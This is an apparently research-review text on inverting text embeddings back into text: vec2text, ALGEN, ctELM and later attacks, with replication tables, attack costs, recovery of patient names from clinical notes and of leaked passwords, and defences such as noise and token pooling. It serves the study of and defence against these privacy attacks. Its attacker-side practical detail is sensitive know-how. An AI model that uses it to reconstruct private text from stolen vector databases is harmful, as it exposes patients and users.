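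Beam search requires many more queries. At a width of 8, the largest that Morris and colleagues tried, the attacker embeds up to 64 texts per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. For 32-token texts, that is about 100,000 tokens, which would cost roughly one cent at the 2023 price of OpenAI's encoder. Inverting a million such vectors would cost about $10,000, so an attacker with a limited budget might invert only the most interesting rows. An open encoder run on the attacker's own machine has no fee per query.

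### What vec2text recovered

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter for GTR on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. They trained two more for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on passages from web pages, one with a limit of 32 tokens and the other with a limit of 128. The test passages were held out from the same collections.

| Encoder and average length | Correction | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
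|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | None | 0% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 1 round | 0% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 20 rounds | 40.2% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 40.6% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 rounds with beam search | 92.0% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | None | 0% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 14.8% | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | 50 rounds with beam search | 60.9% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
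| ada-002, 81 tokens | None | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| ada-002, 81 tokens | 50 rounds | 3.4% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| ada-002, 81 tokens | 50 rounds with beam search | 8.0% | 0.84 | 0.55 |

For GTR, rounds 21 to 50 added almost nothing, whereas beam search more than doubled the exact matches. When Morris and colleagues instead took many outputs from the first model and kept the one closest to the target, only 1.0% were exact. The older methods reproduced none of these longer passages exactly. Song and Raghunathan's approach reached a token F1 of 0.51, and the GPT-2 decoder of Li and colleagues reached 0.47.

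The experiments on ada-002 and GTR used different training and test texts, and a better-trained inverter might narrow the gap between their scores. The lower scores for ada-002 therefore do not show that OpenAI's encoder was safer than GTR.

Some of the drop between 32 and 81 tokens occurs because a longer text has more tokens to get wrong. An inverter that got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would exactly reproduce 72% of 32-token texts but only 44% of 81-token texts. Token F1 also fell, from 0.96 to 0.84, so individual words were harder to recover in the longer passages. An attacker who recovers most of the words of an 81-token message may still learn what it is about and who wrote it.

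Morris and colleagues found a similar decline on BEIR, a group of search datasets on different subjects. The table gives some of their results, in order of average length.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Token F1 of the first guess | Token F1 after correction | BLEU after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 16 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Signal-1M | 24 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
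| Natural Questions | 95 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| FiQA | 104 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| NFCorpus | 128 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| TREC-NEWS | 128 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Vec2text reproduced 66% of the short Quora questions exactly. At 128 tokens it still recovered about half to two-thirds of the words, but a BLEU score of 0.15 means that few were in the right order. Token F1 also differed by 0.13 between NFCorpus, a medical collection, and TREC-NEWS, a news collection, even though their texts are almost the same length, so length does not explain all the differences. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, although many encoders accept thousands and companies often embed longer chunks.

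Words that were common in the training data were easier to recover, but vec2text also recovered some words that never appeared in that data, probably because it can build them from familiar tokens. This matters for surnames and drug names, which an inverter may never have seen as whole words.

### Feedback, starting guesses and training cost

The corrector that Morris and colleagues trained without feedback from the encoder reproduced only 4.2% of texts exactly, against 52.0% for the normal one. Without the embedding of its last guess, it had no new information for making the next one. It stopped improving after a few rounds, while the normal corrector went on finding exact matches.

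The quality of the first guess mattered much less. After 20 rounds, the corrector reproduced 51.6% of the texts exactly when it started from the first model's output, 50.0% from random tokens, 49.8% from the word "the" repeated 32 times, and 52.0% from an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. An attacker therefore does not need to know the subject of a text in advance, as long as the encoder remains available for queries. These percentages are higher than the 40.6% in the main GTR experiment, so the comparisons within each test are more informative than the absolute figures.

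An inverter needs to be trained only once for each encoder. Morris and colleagues took about two days to train their slowest model on four professional graphics cards. The $35 cost of embedding the training texts excludes the queries made during an attack. Morris and colleagues released their code, which Elaasar and Lopes later adapted to newer commercial encoders.

All these tests used unaltered vectors from a known encoder. Morris and colleagues found that small amounts of random noise sharply reduced recovery, but they did not retrain vec2text on noisy vectors.

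### The test on clinical notes

Medical records are a harder and more sensitive target than Wikipedia. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The names in the notes were invented. They kept only notes with at least one name, cut each to 32 tokens and embedded it with GTR. They had trained vec2text on Wikipedia and did not train it further on medical text.

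| | First names | Last names | Full names | Notes reproduced exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 40.0% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 0% | 0.33 |
| After correction | 94.2% | 95.3% | 89.2% | 26.0% | 0.81 |

The first guess rarely contained the full name, but correction raised the rate about eightfold. Vec2text recovered names much more often than whole notes, where abbreviations and unusual punctuation make small mistakes likely. Morris and colleagues used software that labels medical terms and found that vec2text was best at recovering general words for clinical events, such as "arrived" and "transferred". It was worst at detailed descriptions, including terms such as "hypoxic" and the times of procedures. An attacker might therefore learn who the patient was but misread part of the diagnosis or treatment.

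Some errors could also point to the wrong person. One reconstruction changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but correctly described an infant on a breathing tube. The attacker can tell from a similarity below 1 that something is wrong, but not which word. An attacker with the hospital's staff or patient list could easily check the name by trying similar surnames and embedding each version.

The test shows that an attacker can recover names from medical records using an inverter trained only on public text. It tells us less about real hospital databases. A full clinical note is usually far longer than 32 tokens, and the BEIR results suggest that recovery would be much worse if the hospital stored one vector for the whole note. The invented names may also be easier or harder to recover than those of real patients. The test is closer to the situation of a hospital that embeds short entries,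 such as appointment reasons or single lines from a chart.

### Later decoders without feedback

Vec2text has to query the encoder throughout an attack. These queries cost money, may run into rate limits and become impossible if the provider withdraws the encoder. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) uses an inverter that needs the encoder only to create its training pairs.

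The inverter starts with a sequence of mask tokens. A network predicts the tokens at all positions at once, then refines the whole text in further passes. The stolen vector controls how each layer rescales and shifts its activations, so it influences every position in every pass. The network has about 78 million parameters, roughly a third as many as each of vec2text's two models, and an attack takes only eight passes.

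Xiao measured token accuracy, the share of tokens the inverter predicts correctly, on 32-token texts. Training used two million web texts. Accuracy was 81.3% for the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model, 78.5% for EmbeddingGemma and 77.3% for jina-embeddings-v3, another open encoder. For the jina encoder, accuracy fell to 75.2% when Xiao trained the inverter on texts in several languages instead of English alone.

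The 81.3% token accuracy is not comparable to vec2text's 92%, which is an exact-match rate. If errors occurred independently, 81.3% token accuracy would produce a perfect 32-token text only about once in 750 attempts. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true rate is probably higher. The reconstructions' cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original vectors also leaves room for wrong names and numbers.

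The scores are also a poor guide to which encoder is safest. The Qwen3 inverter was trained on nearly three times as many texts, counting repeats, as the EmbeddingGemma inverter. The encoders divide text into tokens differently, so a correct token can represent more text for one encoder than for the other.

Xiao argues that predicting all positions together avoids a weakness of earlier inverters, which write from left to right and cannot go back to fix a mistake. This criticism is fair for the GPT-2 decoder but applies less to vec2text, whose corrector also writes from left to right within a round but can replace any word in the next. For an attacker, the main advantages of Xiao's inverter are that it needs less computation and does not need the encoder after training. An attacker could use it to sort through a large stolen database, then run vec2text on the few rows that look valuable.

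Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) work with longer texts in *ctELM*. They wanted to make embeddings of clinical trials easier to explore, not to attack them, but their system also turns a vector back into text. Like Li and colleagues, they feed the vector to a language model among its ordinary token inputs. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, is more than 20 times the size of the GPT-2 that Li and colleagues mainly used. A two-layer network converts vectors from the open encoder bge-large-en-v1.5 to the size that Llama expects.

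Ondov and colleagues trained the system on about 190,000 abstracts of medical trials. It learned to reproduce an abstract, write one section of it, summarise it in plain language, and list the similarities or differences between two abstracts. A user can therefore request specific information from a vector, such as only the results of the trial.

The abstracts averaged 304 tokens, far beyond the range of vec2text's original tests. Ondov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and reconstructed abstracts. Their best ctELM models averaged 0.87. The published version of vec2text averaged 0.70, and further training on trial abstracts raised this to 0.77. Embedding each section of an abstract separately, running vec2text on each vector and joining the results gave 0.82, still below ctELM despite using several vectors per abstract instead of one.

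These figures suggest that a large language model trained on one type of document can recover the gist of a text too long for vec2text. They do not measure how many names, doses or results were correct. It is also hard to tell how good a score of 0.87 is, because two unrelated trial abstracts may have fairly similar vectors due to their shared format and vocabulary. Ondov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison reflects model size as well as method, because Llama is much larger than T5. They also expect that the model would need separate training for other kinds of documents, such as clinical notes.

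Ondov and colleagues also looked for directions in the vector space that correspond to the age and sex of a trial's participants. They trained a simple classifier to separate, for example, trials on men from trials on women, and used it to find the direction that best separated them. Moving a vector far enough in that direction changed the sex of the participants in the abstract that ctELM wrote, and the same method worked for age. The vectors therefore contained these characteristics in a form that both a simple classifier and a language model could use, which also makes attribute inference possible.

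The system's fluency is a problem for anyone using it to recover real text. Ondov and colleagues averaged the vectors of randomly chosen pairs of abstracts and had ctELM write an abstract from each average. Two medically trained members of the team then tried to tell each result from a real abstract shown beside it. They chose wrongly in 44% of 50 pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With vec2text, which worked from the vectors of real abstracts, they were wrong in 2%.

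From the averaged vectors, ctELM generated abstracts that doctors found believable, although the trials they described didn't exist. An attacker who recovers a fluent and medically sensible abstract from a stolen vector therefore can't assume that its details are true. Embedding the abstract and comparing the result with the stolen vector would give some evidence of its accuracy, but that again requires access to the encoder.

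## Replications and tests on newer embedding models

Most of the evidence on vec2text so far comes from the team that built it, working with English text and two encoders. Since 2024, other researchers have rerun the attack, retrained it from scratch and applied it to newer encoders and other languages. Rerunning a released inverter checks the original measurements, and retraining one checks whether other researchers can get the method to work. These tests used public texts and known encoders, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against a real company's database.

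### Checking the 92% result

Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, found two mistakes in the original experiment on GTR. The training data contained 50.7% of the test passages, so the inverter could have memorised them. The code also left out GTR's last layer, so vec2text was attacking vectors that a normal GTR user would not store. Zhuang and colleagues removed the overlapping passages and trained new inverters with and without the missing layer. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, tested the inverter that Morris and colleagues had released, without retraining it.

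| Inverter for GTR, 32 tokens | Tested by | Exact match, original test passages | Exact match, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Morris and colleagues | 92.0% | – |
| Released version | Seputis and Langerak | 94.0% | – |
| Released version | Zhuang and colleagues | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| Retrained, last layer missing | Zhuang and colleagues | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Retrained, last layer included | Zhuang and colleagues | 94.0% | 90.1% |

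Both teams tested 1,000 passages at a time, so chance alone can move a score near 92% by about 1.7 percentage points in either direction. Neither mistake made much difference. The retrained inverters also had half as much training as the original, which took about five days on one high-end graphics processor.

Another retraining was less successful. *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024), an early version of *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* (Chen, Lent and Bjerva, 2024), reports an exact-match rate of 82% on GTR with the same number of rounds and beam width. The reason for the gap is unclear, but an attacker who trains an inverter can't count on matching the best published one.

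Without beam search, the replications did better than the original. Morris and colleagues reported 40.2% exact matches after 20 rounds, whereas Seputis and Langerak got 58.2% with the released inverter and Chen, Lent and Bjerva got 58% with their own. An attacker who skips beam search to limit queries would therefore probably recover more than Morris and colleagues reported. Seputis and Langerak also varied the beam width from 1 to 32 and the number of rounds from 1 to 128. When running time was limited, adding rounds usually helped more than widening the beam.

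### Text length and unfamiliar text

The results on OpenAI's ada-002 are harder to check, because Morris and colleagues released only the inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. On passages averaging 81 tokens, Seputis and Langerak recovered 8.1% exactly, close to the original 8.0%. The original 60.9% rate on 32-token passages came from a separate inverter that was never made public. Using the 128-token inverter on these passages, Seputis and Langerak recovered only 4.8% exactly, with a token F1 of 0.74 compared with the original 0.96. Their test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 60.9% result.

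Correction barely worked in this setting. BLEU was 0.41 after one round, 0.38 after 20, and 0.43 after 50 rounds with beam search. When Seputis and Langerak tried a range of lengths, each inverter did best near the length it was trained on, which was 32 tokens for GTR and 128 for ada-002. They could not explain why the ada-002 inverter did so badly at 32 tokens, but suspect that Morris and colleagues had tuned it to complement the unreleased one.

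Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same inverter reached a token F1 of 0.99 on Quora questions averaging 16 tokens. Those questions are complete, whereas the 32-token passages are cut off at the token limit. An inverter trained mostly on complete passages may do badly on text that stops mid-sentence. If so, how a database owner splits documents into chunks would affect how much text an attacker recovers. An attacker who doesn't know the length of the original text could train inverters for several lengths and keep the reconstruction whose embedding is closest to the stolen vector.

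Seputis and Langerak also repeated the tests on BEIR, whose subjects differ from those in the inverter's training data.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Token F1, original | Token F1, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Signal-1M | 24 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| BioASQ | 127 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| SciFact | 127 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
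| TREC-NEWS | 128 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The replicators suggest two reasons for the lower scores. Morris and colleagues appear, from the original logs, to have used several versions of the inverter, some with more training than the released one. They also tested as few as 90 texts from some datasets, while the replication used 200 from each. Small samples should push some scores up and others down, yet none of the replication's token F1 scores was higher than the original. A better-trained inverter therefore seems the likelier explanation. The replication shows what an attacker can do with the free, released inverter, and an attacker who paid for more training could probably do better.

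### Passwords

Passwords lack the surrounding words that may help an inverter recover names from a clinical note. Seputis and Langerak took 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000webhost and embedded each separately. They then ran the two released inverters, which Morris and colleagues had not trained specifically on passwords.

| Password strength | Example | Average tokens | Exact match, ada-002 | Token F1, ada-002 | Exact match, GTR | Token F1, GTR |
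|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | mafia4 | 3.5 | 36% | 0.36 | 0% | 0.37 |
| Medium | tribon1399 | 4.6 | 22% | 0.22 | 0% | 0.21 |
| Hard | Nijiclanevolutionteam4 | 11.2 | 4% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.03 |

Seputis and Langerak do not know why the GTR inverter failed, though they mention its smaller training set as a possible cause. Another possibility is that it returned many complete passwords but added or repeated something. For ada-002, the token F1 scores nearly equal the exact-match rates, as they would if the score treated each password as a single word. The GTR inverter has similar F1 scores, even though its exact-match rate is 0%. Its training passages were all cut to 32 tokens, so it may not have learned to stop after four tokens. The 0% exact-match rate is therefore weak evidence that GTR vectors protect passwords.

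Few organisations would deliberately embed a list of passwords, but people do paste passwords into chat messages and support tickets. The test doesn't show how often vec2text would recover a password from the middle of a longer message.

### The replication of the generative attack

*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Li and colleagues' experiments with the GPT-2 inverter, using the same five encoders and two datasets. Its token F1 scores were all within 0.013 of the originals.

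The older attacks did much better than Li and colleagues had reported. On casual conversations, the network that predicts one word at a time reached a token F1 of 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 in the original paper. On the Wikipedia-based text, it beat GPT-2 on all five encoders by 0.01 to 0.03, even though it could predict only ten words per sentence. Tragoudaras and colleagues found that the published code and the paper used different settings for the older attacks, which may explain some of the difference.

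GPT-2 was still better at recovering names. It recovered 26% to 51% of the named entities in the conversations, while the older network recovered less than 2%. On the Wikipedia-based text, GPT-2 recovered 12% to 17% and the older network 2% to 3%. The main conclusion of Li and colleagues therefore still holds, but token F1 is poor evidence for it, because a network can match GPT-2 on that score while missing nearly all the names.

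Tragoudaras and colleagues also tested whether vectors reveal text from an encoder's own training data. They took Wikipedia sentences that they say the encoders had been trained on, and had a language model hide the names and places and suggest plausible replacements. They then embedded each sentence with those words hidden and gave the vector to the GPT-2 inverter. For one encoder, the average log-probability was −10.4 for the original words and −13.3 for the replacements. If these are natural logarithms, an original token was on average about 19 times as likely as a replacement token. Without the vector, the averages were −11.1 and −11.3.

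They conclude that the encoder had memorised the hidden details. However, the rest of each sentence stayed visible, and the real names usually fit it better than the replacements. One altered sentence, for example, put the Kingdom of Bavaria in the Austro-Hungarian Empire. An encoder with some general knowledge could produce the same gap without having memorised the sentence. Testing an encoder never trained on these sentences would help separate the two explanations.

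### How an encoder's design affects recovery

Ready-made encoders differ in many ways, so comparing them reveals little about which design choices matter. Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained several versions of DPR (dense passage retrieval), a search encoder built on BERT, changing one feature at a time. They trained a separate vec2text inverter for each version. They measured search quality by how often the top ten passages retrieved for a question included one that contained the answer.

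| Encoder | Pooling | Similarity measure | Numbers per vector | Answer in first ten | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no search training | First token | Dot product | 768 | 10.1% | 11.7% | 0.73 |
| BERT, no search training | Average | Cosine | 768 | 28.3% | 51.6% | 0.94 |
| DPR | First token | Dot product | 768 | 74.8% | 43.0% | 0.91 |
| DPR | First token | Cosine | 768 | 74.8% | 50.0% | 0.92 |
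| DPR | Average | Cosine | 768 | 74.5% | 57.9% | 0.95 |
| DPR | First token | Dot product | 256 | 73.1% | 5.9% | 0.60 |
| DPR built on SimLM | First token | Dot product | 768 | 75.0% | 63.1% | 0.97 |

Averaging token vectors raised the exact-match rate from 50.0% to 57.9% without improving search. Zhuang and colleagues suspect this is because averaging includes every token's vector directly, while a first-token encoder has to learn to gather the information in one place. They advise operators to consider avoiding averaged vectors. Changing the similarity measure from dot product to cosine also raised the rate, from 43.0% to 50.0%.

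These differences may not be reliable. In a later experiment, Zhuang and colleagues report an exact-match rate of 54.6% for what appears to be the same DPR encoder that scored 43.0% earlier. If two runs on one encoder can differ by almost 12 points, a gap of seven or eight points between designs could come from how the inverter was trained. The much larger gap for BERT without search training supports the warning about averaging, although that comparison also changed the similarity measure.

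Cutting the vector from 768 numbers to 256 reduced exact matches from 43.0% to 5.9%, a drop too large to explain in this way, while the drop in search quality was not statistically significant. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, since 256 numbers can hold far more information than a 32-token text contains. The smaller vector may keep less of the wording, or keep it in a form that vec2text has trouble decoding. With a token F1 of 0.60, an attacker still recovers many of the words.

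SimLM is a version of BERT with an extra training stage, in which a weak decoder restores missing or altered words using the text's vector. This stage resembles inverter training and makes the encoder store more of the text in the vector. The extra training improved search slightly but raised exact matches to 63.1%. Zhuang and colleagues tested only passages from one collection, which they also used to train both their DPR encoders and their inverters.

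### Newer commercial encoders

GTR and ada-002, the encoders attacked in earlier work, date from 2021 and 2022. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published results for two commercial encoders that the original study had not covered, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained a new vec2text inverter for each, and another for GTR, and tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The attack used at most five rounds of correction, with a single guess at a time, and stopped early if the similarity did not improve.

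| Exact match | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts are chatbot requests that contain words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not patient records. Many follow set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which probably makes them easier to reconstruct. The results for the paraphrases support this explanation. Each paraphrase has roughly the same meaning as one of the general instructions but less familiar wording, and all three inverters recovered fewer of them. Elaasar and Lopes did not run a test without the vector, so they could not measure how much of the text a language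 model would have guessed without it.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 92% that Morris and colleagues obtained. Their attack could check up to 3,200 candidates for each text, compared with about five in Elaasar and Lopes's. Their inverter was also trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages and tested on others like them, whereas Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested it on much shorter texts of other kinds. The experiments on ada-002 suggest that such a mismatch can substantially lower recovery rates. Both studies attacked the same GTR encoder, so the drop from 92% to between 6% and 15% must come from differences in the attack and the texts.

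The table also does not show that OpenAI's encoder is the least safe of the three. It covers only one type of attack and one training run for each encoder, and the training runs differed. The OpenAI inverter went through 136,772 weight updates, compared with 45,592 for Mistral's and 34,194 for GTR's, although the reported speeds and running times imply that all three processed about the same amount of text. Some encoders may also suit this inverter better than others.

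The ranking by exact match follows vector size (1,536, 1,024 and 768 dimensions). Zhuang and colleagues' experiment with 256-dimensional vectors makes a connection plausible. However, GTR beat mistral-embed on BLEU for the paraphrases, 0.24 to 0.14, and the three encoders differ in many ways besides vector size. Elaasar and Lopes say that testing the connection would require several vector sizes from the same encoder.

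The results matter mainly because the attack took little computation. With at most five rounds of correction, it recovered almost half of the health-related requests from vectors produced by a commercial service. A longer search would probably recover more.

### Languages other than English

Chen, Lent and Bjerva attacked multilingual-e5-base, an open multilingual encoder. On English Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, their inverter reproduced 35% exactly, compared with 82% for GTR, possibly because GTR and the inverter both come from T5. They then tested sentences from news and everyday life in four languages. In one experiment the attacker knew the language and used an inverter trained on it, while in another a single inverter handled all four languages.

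| Exact match, 32 tokens | Inverter for one language | Inverter for four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| French | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| German | 47.4% | 29.6% |
| English | 12.0% | 7.4% |

*Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* offers no firm explanation for the low English score. English had the most training data, and a check for translation effects found none. Measuring length in tokens may be partly responsible. T5's token vocabulary was built mainly for English, so 32 tokens probably cover fewer Spanish words than English ones, which leaves less Spanish text to recover. The table is therefore weak evidence that Spanish speakers are at greater risk.

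The four-language inverter was trained on about 1.2 million sentences per language, compared with 3 to 5 million for the single-language inverters. It still came within about eight points of them in Spanish and five in French. An attacker can therefore recover much of a stolen text without knowing its language, at least if the inverter was trained on that language.

An inverter often writes in the language of its training data even when the stolen text is in another. Chen, Lent and Bjerva gave a German-trained inverter the vector of an English news sentence about Donald Trump asking the FBI's Andrew McCabe about his vote in 2016. It produced a German sentence with nearly the same meaning. Because BLEU and exact match miss such leaks, the researchers translated the output back into the original language before scoring it. For an English-trained inverter on French texts, this raised BLEU from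 0.05 to 0.12, still a low score. *ALGEN* (2025) reports the same problem with a French definition of an organic compound containing only carbon, which the inverter rendered in English as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". *LAGO* (2025) later used known similarities between languages to improve cross-lingual attacks.

Chen and colleagues suggest that multilingual models may be more vulnerable than English ones, partly because defences designed for English may fail on them. In their tests on English passages, however, multilingual-e5-base was harder to invert than GTR, so the results do not show that multilingual encoders are easier to invert in general.

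A larger study, *Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), covered 20 languages from eight families and 12 scripts. Languages in Arabic and Cyrillic scripts were especially easy to invert, as were Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi. The study also found that output in the wrong language sometimes weakened the attack considerably, but followed patterns that an attacker could learn to exploit. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) explains that the inverter was built on mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and attacked the same multilingual-e5-base encoder. The findings may therefore reflect how well mT5 writes each language as well as how much information the vectors contain.

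### Page images stored as many vectors

Some newer search systems work on images of pages and store many vectors for each one. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, attacked an encoder that divides a page into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and produces a vector of 320 numbers for each patch. An average page has 1,241 vectors, or about 397,000 numbers, roughly 500 times as many as a GTR vector. For a query with vectors q₁, q₂, … and a page with vectors d₁, d₂, …, the relevance score is

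S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ·dⱼ)

The system finds the best-matching patch for each query vector and adds up the match scores. The order of the page's vectors doesn't affect the total.

Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors. The generator uses the stolen vectors to turn random noise into a picture of the page in 50 steps. The attacker needs no leaked pairs of pages and vectors, and does not have to know the encoder in advance. Liu and colleagues compared the stolen vectors with those that 13 public encoders gave to reference pages, and identified the right encoder in all 26,000 trials. They also worked out the page's proportions from the vectors. Patches directly above one another tend to have similar vectors, so the similarities repeat at intervals of one row. This method gave the right proportions for 99.2% of pages.

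They then ran text-recognition software on the generated pages and compared the output with the original text. They also used each generated page as a search query to check whether the original page ranked first among 19,252 pages. The test covered 2,000 pages, and the text scores exclude those with fewer than 20 words.

| How the vectors were stored | Words recovered | Numbers, capitalised words and acronyms recovered | Source page ranked first |
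|---|---|---|---|
| In their original order | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Merged to a third as many | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Merged to a ninth as many | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order by the attacker | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| Baseline: most similar training page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

The baseline is needed because pages of the same kind share many words. An attacker who submitted the most similar public page would match 23.4% of the words without inverting anything. The inverter recovered twice as many words as this baseline, and three times as many numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, when the vectors were in their original order. Pages that Liu and colleagues generated without any vectors matched only 0.1% of the words.

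Shuffling a page's vectors doesn't reduce search quality, but an attacker can largely undo it. The encoder computes each vector using the whole page as context, so the vector retains some information about its patch's position. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict each vector's row and column, then used the predictions to assign every vector to a place on the page. The predictions were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns. That was accurate enough to identify the source page 93.5% of the time, but word recovery rose only to the level of the baseline. Lines and blocks of text often appeared at the wrong height on the page.

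Token pooling, which merges similar vectors, was a better defence. It kept 99.2% of the original nDCG@10 with a third of the vectors and 97.8% with a ninth. But Liu and colleagues did not try to infer where merged vectors belonged on the page, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

The results also depended heavily on the encoder. With a second encoder, the inverter recovered 7.9% of the words from unshuffled vectors, below that encoder's baseline of 22.3%, although the source page still ranked first for 70.2% of the generated pages. The second attack's smaller training set did not cause the low word recovery, since training on the same set raised the first encoder's word recovery to 55.5%. Both encoders come from the same family of models, so other designs remain untested.

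Even a good reconstruction can contain errors that are hard to spot. Liu and colleagues chose a section of a statistical table as an example. The inverter reproduced 59 of its 60 numbers but changed the other from 58 to −53. They suggest that an attacker could generate several versions of a page and trust only the details that appear in all of them, but they did not test this.

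## Experiments with little or no training data

To train a vec2text inverter, an attacker needs millions of texts paired with their vectors from the target encoder, and has to repeat this for every new encoder. Since 2025, researchers have tried to invert embeddings with less training data. The attack in *ALGEN* needs about a thousand pairs. The attacks in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) need none. In both, a ready-made language model proposes text, which the attacker checks by querying the target encoder. All three attacks tend to recover the subject of a text and some of its key terms, but rarely the exact wording.

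### How ALGEN works

Chen, Xu and Bjerva's ALGEN divides inversion into generating text from a vector and converting vectors from the target encoder's space to that of an encoder the attacker controls. Only the conversion depends on the target encoder.

The attacker first trains a generator on embeddings from their own encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva used Flan-T5-small, an open model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. They averaged the encoder's token vectors, scaled the average to length 1, and trained the decoder to reproduce the text from it. Training on 150,000 web texts took three hours on one graphics card. An attacker can finish this training before stealing anything and use the same generator against any encoder.

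The next step is alignment. The attacker takes some texts whose vectors from the target encoder they hold, and embeds the same texts with their own encoder. Let V be the matrix of target vectors, with one row per text, and A the matrix of the attacker's own vectors. The method of least squares finds the matrix W that minimises

‖A − VW‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of A and VW. Setting its derivative to zero gives the solution:

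W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

This takes one calculation and no training. To invert a stolen vector e, the attacker computes eW and passes it to the generator, without querying the target encoder.

For example, suppose both encoders produce vectors of two numbers, and the attacker has three texts.

| Text | Vector from the target encoder | Vector from the attacker's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
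| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Texts A and B suggest that the attacker's space is the target's space after a quarter turn. But a quarter turn would send text C to (−0.8, 0.6), not to its actual position at (−0.6, 0.8). No matrix fits all three texts, so least squares finds a compromise:

(x, y) → (0.06x − 0.92y, 1.06x + 0.08y)

This sends text C to (−0.7, 0.7), halfway between the two positions, and moves texts A and B slightly away from their true positions. A stolen vector (0.8, 0.6) becomes about (−0.50, 0.90), and the generator writes a text from that vector.

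Real vectors often have more entries than the attacker has pairs. Vectors from OpenAI's ada-002 have 1,536 entries, for example, and Chen, Xu and Bjerva mostly used 1,000 pairs. Many different matrices then fit all the pairs perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the map will work on other texts. The inverse in the formula also does not exist in this case. A standard substitute, the pseudo-inverse, selects the matrix with the smallest entries among those that fit.

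### Whether ALGEN needs the leaked texts

Later papers disagree about what an attacker needs to use ALGEN. Raelijohn and colleagues say the attack requires a few leaked vectors without their texts, plus query access to the encoder, while Kim and colleagues say it requires a few leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

The method requires pairs of leaked texts and embeddings, because the attacker has to run the texts through their own encoder to build the matrix A. The abstract of *ALGEN* may cause confusion by describing the attack as working "without training on leaked data", which is true only of the generator.

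An attacker can get the pairs from a leak or, with query access, create them by embedding texts of their own choosing. Kim and colleagues embedded 1,000 texts this way when they tested ALGEN. An attacker who has only vectors, without their texts or query access, would have to align the two spaces in some other way.

### What ALGEN recovered

Chen, Xu and Bjerva tested ALGEN on 200 texts from the web collection they had also used to train the generator. For comparison, they trained vec2text on the same 1,000 pairs for four of the encoders.

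| Target encoder | ROUGE-L, ALGEN | ROUGE-L, vec2text with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| mT5 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| GTR | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.41 | – |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.41 | – |

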